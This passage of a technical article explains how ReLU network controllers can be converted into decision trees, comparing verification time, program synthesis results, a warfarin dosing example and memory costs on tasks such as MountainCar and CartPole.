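- u = 3 or h ≤ 0.001
- u = 1 or h > 0.001

The first two conditions only define h as max(0, b). The tree's formula doesn't contain h, so it needs just two:

- u = 3 or b ≤ 0.001
- u = 1 or b > 0.001

Part of the simplification comes from merging, since the three-leaf tree also tests the sign of b. But even without merging, each path through a tree is a list of linear inequalities in the state, followed by one action, so the solver needs no variables for hidden units.

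The difference grows with time because the formula needs a copy of the controller for every step. A network with 64 hidden units adds 64 choices like "h = 0 or h = b" per step, or 2,432 over 38 steps. The tree avoids these choices, but its formula has to describe every leaf at every step, so conversion is likely to help only if the pruned tree is small.

### Proving many steps at once

Chang and colleagues tested this on MountainCar and CartPole, the two simulated tasks they also used to measure tree sizes. In MountainCar, the car starts at rest at a position between −0.11 and −0.1 and must reach 0.5 within T steps. This starting interval lies outside the task's standard one, −0.6 to −0.4, and is a twentieth as wide. The hill's slope involves a cosine, which Chang and colleagues enclose between straight lines. A proof remains valid under this approximation, but the solver may report failures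 that the real system can't produce.

In CartPole, the cart and pole start at rest, with the cart's position and the pole's angle both between −0.1 and 0. The property requires the pole to be within 12 degrees of upright after T steps, but allows a larger tilt before then. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, requiring a tilt of at least 12 degrees.)

The one-shot method puts all T steps into a single formula. For both networks and trees, Chang and colleagues used an in-house solver that combines the logic solver Z3 with the optimisation software Gurobi. They set a time limit of 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. The solver exceeded this limit beyond 38 steps for a MountainCar network with one hidden unit, and beyond 64 steps for the equivalent tree with three leaves.

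A rough count suggests why the gain is limited. At each step, the network's formula has six combinations (two states of the hidden unit times three actions), while the tree has three leaves. The number of combinations multiplies with every step, reaching 6^38 ≈ 4 × 10^29 for the network after 38 steps and 3^64 ≈ 3 × 10^30 for the tree after 64. The similarity of these totals may be a coincidence, because solvers discard most combinations without examining them, but it fits the general pattern that conversion slows the exponential growth without stopping it.

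On CartPole, the solver couldn't get beyond 10 steps within the limit for any controller, network or tree. In the standard simulation, 10 steps last a fifth of a second.

### Proving one step at a time

The second method splits the problem into short pieces:

1. Start with the rectangle of allowed starting states.
2. Find a rectangle that contains every state the machine can reach after s steps.
3. Use that rectangle as the new set of starting states and repeat until step T.

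With s = 1, each formula contains only one copy of the controller, but the rectangles also include states the machine can't reach. Suppose a car's position and velocity both lie between 0 and 1, and each step adds the velocity to the position. After one step, the position lies between 0 and 2, so the rectangle includes position 0 with velocity 1. But a car with velocity 1 has moved to at least position 1. Such errors build up over time, so the method may fail to prove a true property.

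Chang and colleagues used this method for 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 steps of CartPole. Their networks included a MountainCar network with two layers of 32 units and two CartPole networks with one or two layers of eight units. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on MountainCar, but only up to twice as fast on CartPole. The speedup was larger for networks with more layers.

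The smaller gain on CartPole is plausible, since its four state variables make its trees grow faster. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), which checks networks that mark the boundary of a safe region, also found that the number of state variables affected running time most.

### What the comparison leaves out

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that verification times for trees and networks aren't comparable if they come from different software. Using the same solver for both models avoids this problem. But a general solver may be a poor choice for the network, which engineers would normally verify with a tool designed for networks.

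Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) list several such tools in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum and NNV. Some calculate bounds on the network's output and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN can split on whether a hidden unit is on or off, which amounts to growing part of the tree of sign tests. It can stop exploring a branch once the bounds settle the question there, whereas a full conversion has to continue to the leaves.

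Most tools in the survey check a single decision, such as whether the controller can choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Checking a whole sequence of steps also requires a model of the machine. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes packages that can do this, including CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. Chang and colleagues didn't compare their trees with any of these, and no later study seems to have done so. The 21-fold speed-up therefore applies only to their own solver.

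Engineers can also simplify the network without turning it into a tree. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes units whose sign is fixed over the inputs in question, producing a smaller network that behaves identically on those inputs. The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLU units on average, and up to 95 times fewer. They use a file format that most verification tools accept, and this approach avoids the risk of an exponentially large tree.

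### Trees designed for verification

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) instead uses VIPER, a method that trains a tree whose tests each use one input to imitate a network. The tree then replaces the network as the controller, so imitation errors don't invalidate a proof about the tree, although it may perform worse than the network. The paper's CartPole proof covered 10 steps and relied on several approximations.

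König and colleagues went much further with one-input trees trained directly on the task. When their verifier finds states that lead to failure, they continue training the tree from those states and verify it again. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No tree reached the target of 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. On MountainCar with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position.

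These results don't carry over directly to converted networks. In a tree with one-input tests, every leaf covers a box, and the overlap of two boxes is a box, so the verifier can split a set of states exactly by comparing endpoints. A converted tree has oblique tests. Suppose the states fill the square where a and b are both between 0 and 1, and the test is a + b > 1. The test cuts the square into two triangles, but the smallest box around either triangle is the whole square, so a verifier that works only with boxes would have to check both actions for every state in the square.

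*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells from the start, so the verifier doesn't have to calculate bounds on a network's activations. As with one-input trees, this requires choosing the type of controller before training.

### Training a small network to get a program

Conversion can also produce programs. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) use it to write a controller made of if-then-else statements and linear formulas. Searching for such a program directly is difficult, so they train a small ReLU network and convert it.

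The training method uses two networks. The actor chooses the actions, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. Only the actor is converted into a program, so the critic can have two hidden layers of 256 units while the actor stays very small. The conversion, called RES, gives the tree one level for each of the actor's hidden units, so an actor with six hidden units becomes a program with at most six tests in a row and 64 leaves. Each leaf has a linear formula for every action, such as the force on each joint of a simulated robot.

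Orfanos and Lelis compared RES with four other ways of producing programs of the same depth:

- **VIPER** imitates a trained network with a one-input tree.
- **LM-VIPER** also puts linear formulas in the leaves.
- **NDPS** searches for a program that behaves like a trained network.
- **π-PRL** trains an oblique tree directly by gradient descent.

The table shows average rewards on eight simulated control tasks, where higher is better. The last two columns are for larger actors with 32 hidden units.

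| Task | VIPER | LM-VIPER | NDPS | π-PRL | RES, 6 units | RES, 32 units | Patterns used, 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.2 | −4.2 | −5.8 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | 510 |
| Walker2D | 771 | 4,600 | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 | 340 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 2,052 | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,763 | 3,485 | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 | 2,000 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,505 | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 | 2,200 |
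| Swimmer | 363 | 362 | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 | 190 |
| BipedalWalker | 193 | 301 | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 | 5,000 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −225 | −147 | −145 | −137 | −142 | 260 |

With six units, RES has the best score of the five small programs on Hopper, Swimmer and Pendulum. Orfanos and Lelis say that it beats π-PRL on six of the eight tasks, but in their figures it does so on only five, because π-PRL is also ahead on Walker2D. The main advantage of RES is that training still takes little computation as the program grows, because it trains an ordinary network. π-PRL has to evaluate every branch during training, so each extra level doubles the computation.

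The larger programs score better on most tasks but are much harder to read. Orfanos and Lelis prune them by keeping only the branches that the controller follows while running, and report a pruned depth of roughly 8 to 12. They calculate this depth as the base-2 logarithm of the number of activation patterns that occurred in 100 episodes. That is the depth of a perfectly balanced tree, so real paths may be longer. It corresponds to about 190 to 5,000 patterns, each with its own formula. The pruned program has no formula for patterns that didn't occur in those episodes.

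The smallest programs are easy to understand. For the continuous version of MountainCar, one hidden unit was enough, so the program has one test and two leaves. The car's velocity dominates the test and the formula in one leaf. That leaf accelerates the car to the right as hard as possible, and the other accelerates it to the left. Orfanos and Lelis simplify the program by hand to a single rule: the car accelerates left if it is moving left, and otherwise accelerates right. This rule is no longer an exact copy, but it scored 92.2 compared with 92.8 for the original, and 90 counts as solving the task.

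Their program for balancing a pendulum also has one test, but it is harder to read. Its leaves are PID controllers, standard controllers that react to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. In one leaf, the weights on the summed error depend on the pendulum's state, so the formula multiplies two changing quantities and isn't linear. Linear programming alone can't verify such a leaf. Orfanos and Lelis didn't test whether people could understand any of their programs.

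### Choosing a treatment

The same conversion works for one-off decisions. In *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks*, Sun and Tsiourvas (2023) train a network with one output per treatment. Each output predicts how badly a patient would do on that treatment, and the network recommends the treatment with the lowest output.

This was tested on data from 4,416 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies about tenfold between people. Each network classified the patient's dose as low, medium or high. A network with five layers of 100 units was correct for 68.3% of patients. A network with one layer of five units, each using a single feature, was correct for 64.5% and converted to a tree with five leaves. The best tree with one-input tests trained directly on the data was correct for 63.6%, only slightly less than the small network.

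Sun and Tsiourvas can also build a rule into the network, for example that patients with a body mass index (BMI) above 30 must not receive a low dose. An extra part of the network detects these patients and adds 1,000 to the predicted outcome for the low dose, so that it never wins. One test in the resulting tree is

1,000 × (BMI > 30) − 0.76 × (VKORC1 A/A) ≥ −0.16,

where each bracket is 1 if the patient has that characteristic and 0 otherwise. VKORC1 A/A is a genetic variant. If BMI is above 30, the first term makes the test true and the patient gets a medium dose. For other patients, the test is true only without the variant, and those with it get a low dose. The constrained tree was correct for 64.3% of patients, almost the same as without the rule.

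### The cost of running the tree

A controller on a small chip may have little memory and little time for each decision. The toy networks discussed earlier needed fewer operations as trees but more memory, slightly more in some cases and considerably more in others. For larger networks, the extra memory grows much faster than the saving in arithmetic.

The table compares four of the layouts used by Chang and colleagues. The figures for the trees are upper limits calculated from the bounds on their number of leaves, and they include only the weights and constants in the tests.

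| Task and hidden layers | Stored numbers: network | Stored numbers: tree | Multiplications: network | Multiplications: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 64 | 387 | 24,969 | 320 | 132 |
| MountainCar, 64 and 64 | 4,547 | 52 million | 4,416 | 260 |
| CartPole, 8 | 58 | 1,625 | 48 | 36 |
| CartPole, 8 and 8 | 130 | 265,685 | 112 | 68 |

The tree saves multiplications because each test uses only the original inputs. In the MountainCar network with two layers of 64 units, a second-layer unit needs 64 multiplications, while its test in the tree needs two. But at four bytes per number, the tree could take up to 208 megabytes, compared with about 18 kilobytes for the network. With many inputs, the tree can also need more multiplications than the network. For a 784-pixel image, a second-layer unit may need 784 multiplications in the tree but only 64 in the network.

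A tree can use fewer multiplications than the network and still take longer to reach a decision. A processor can carry out many of the network's multiplications at once, and a small network's weights fit into the processor's fastest memory. The tree's tests have to run one after another, and the next node may be in slower memory.

Kohler and colleagues measured the running time and size of trees and ReLU networks that imitate larger networks. They rewrote every controller as plain Python code without parallel operations, so that differences in software wouldn't affect the results. The trees ran faster, but the networks could take up less space for a similar number of parameters. However, they fitted their trees to data at a chosen size, so the results are little help in predicting the size of an exact conversion.

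Chang and colleagues found that trees converted from deeper networks took longer to run. They suggest using the tree for verification and the network to control the machine, so the device doesn't have to store the tree. Anything proved about the tree also holds for the network, apart from rounding errors.
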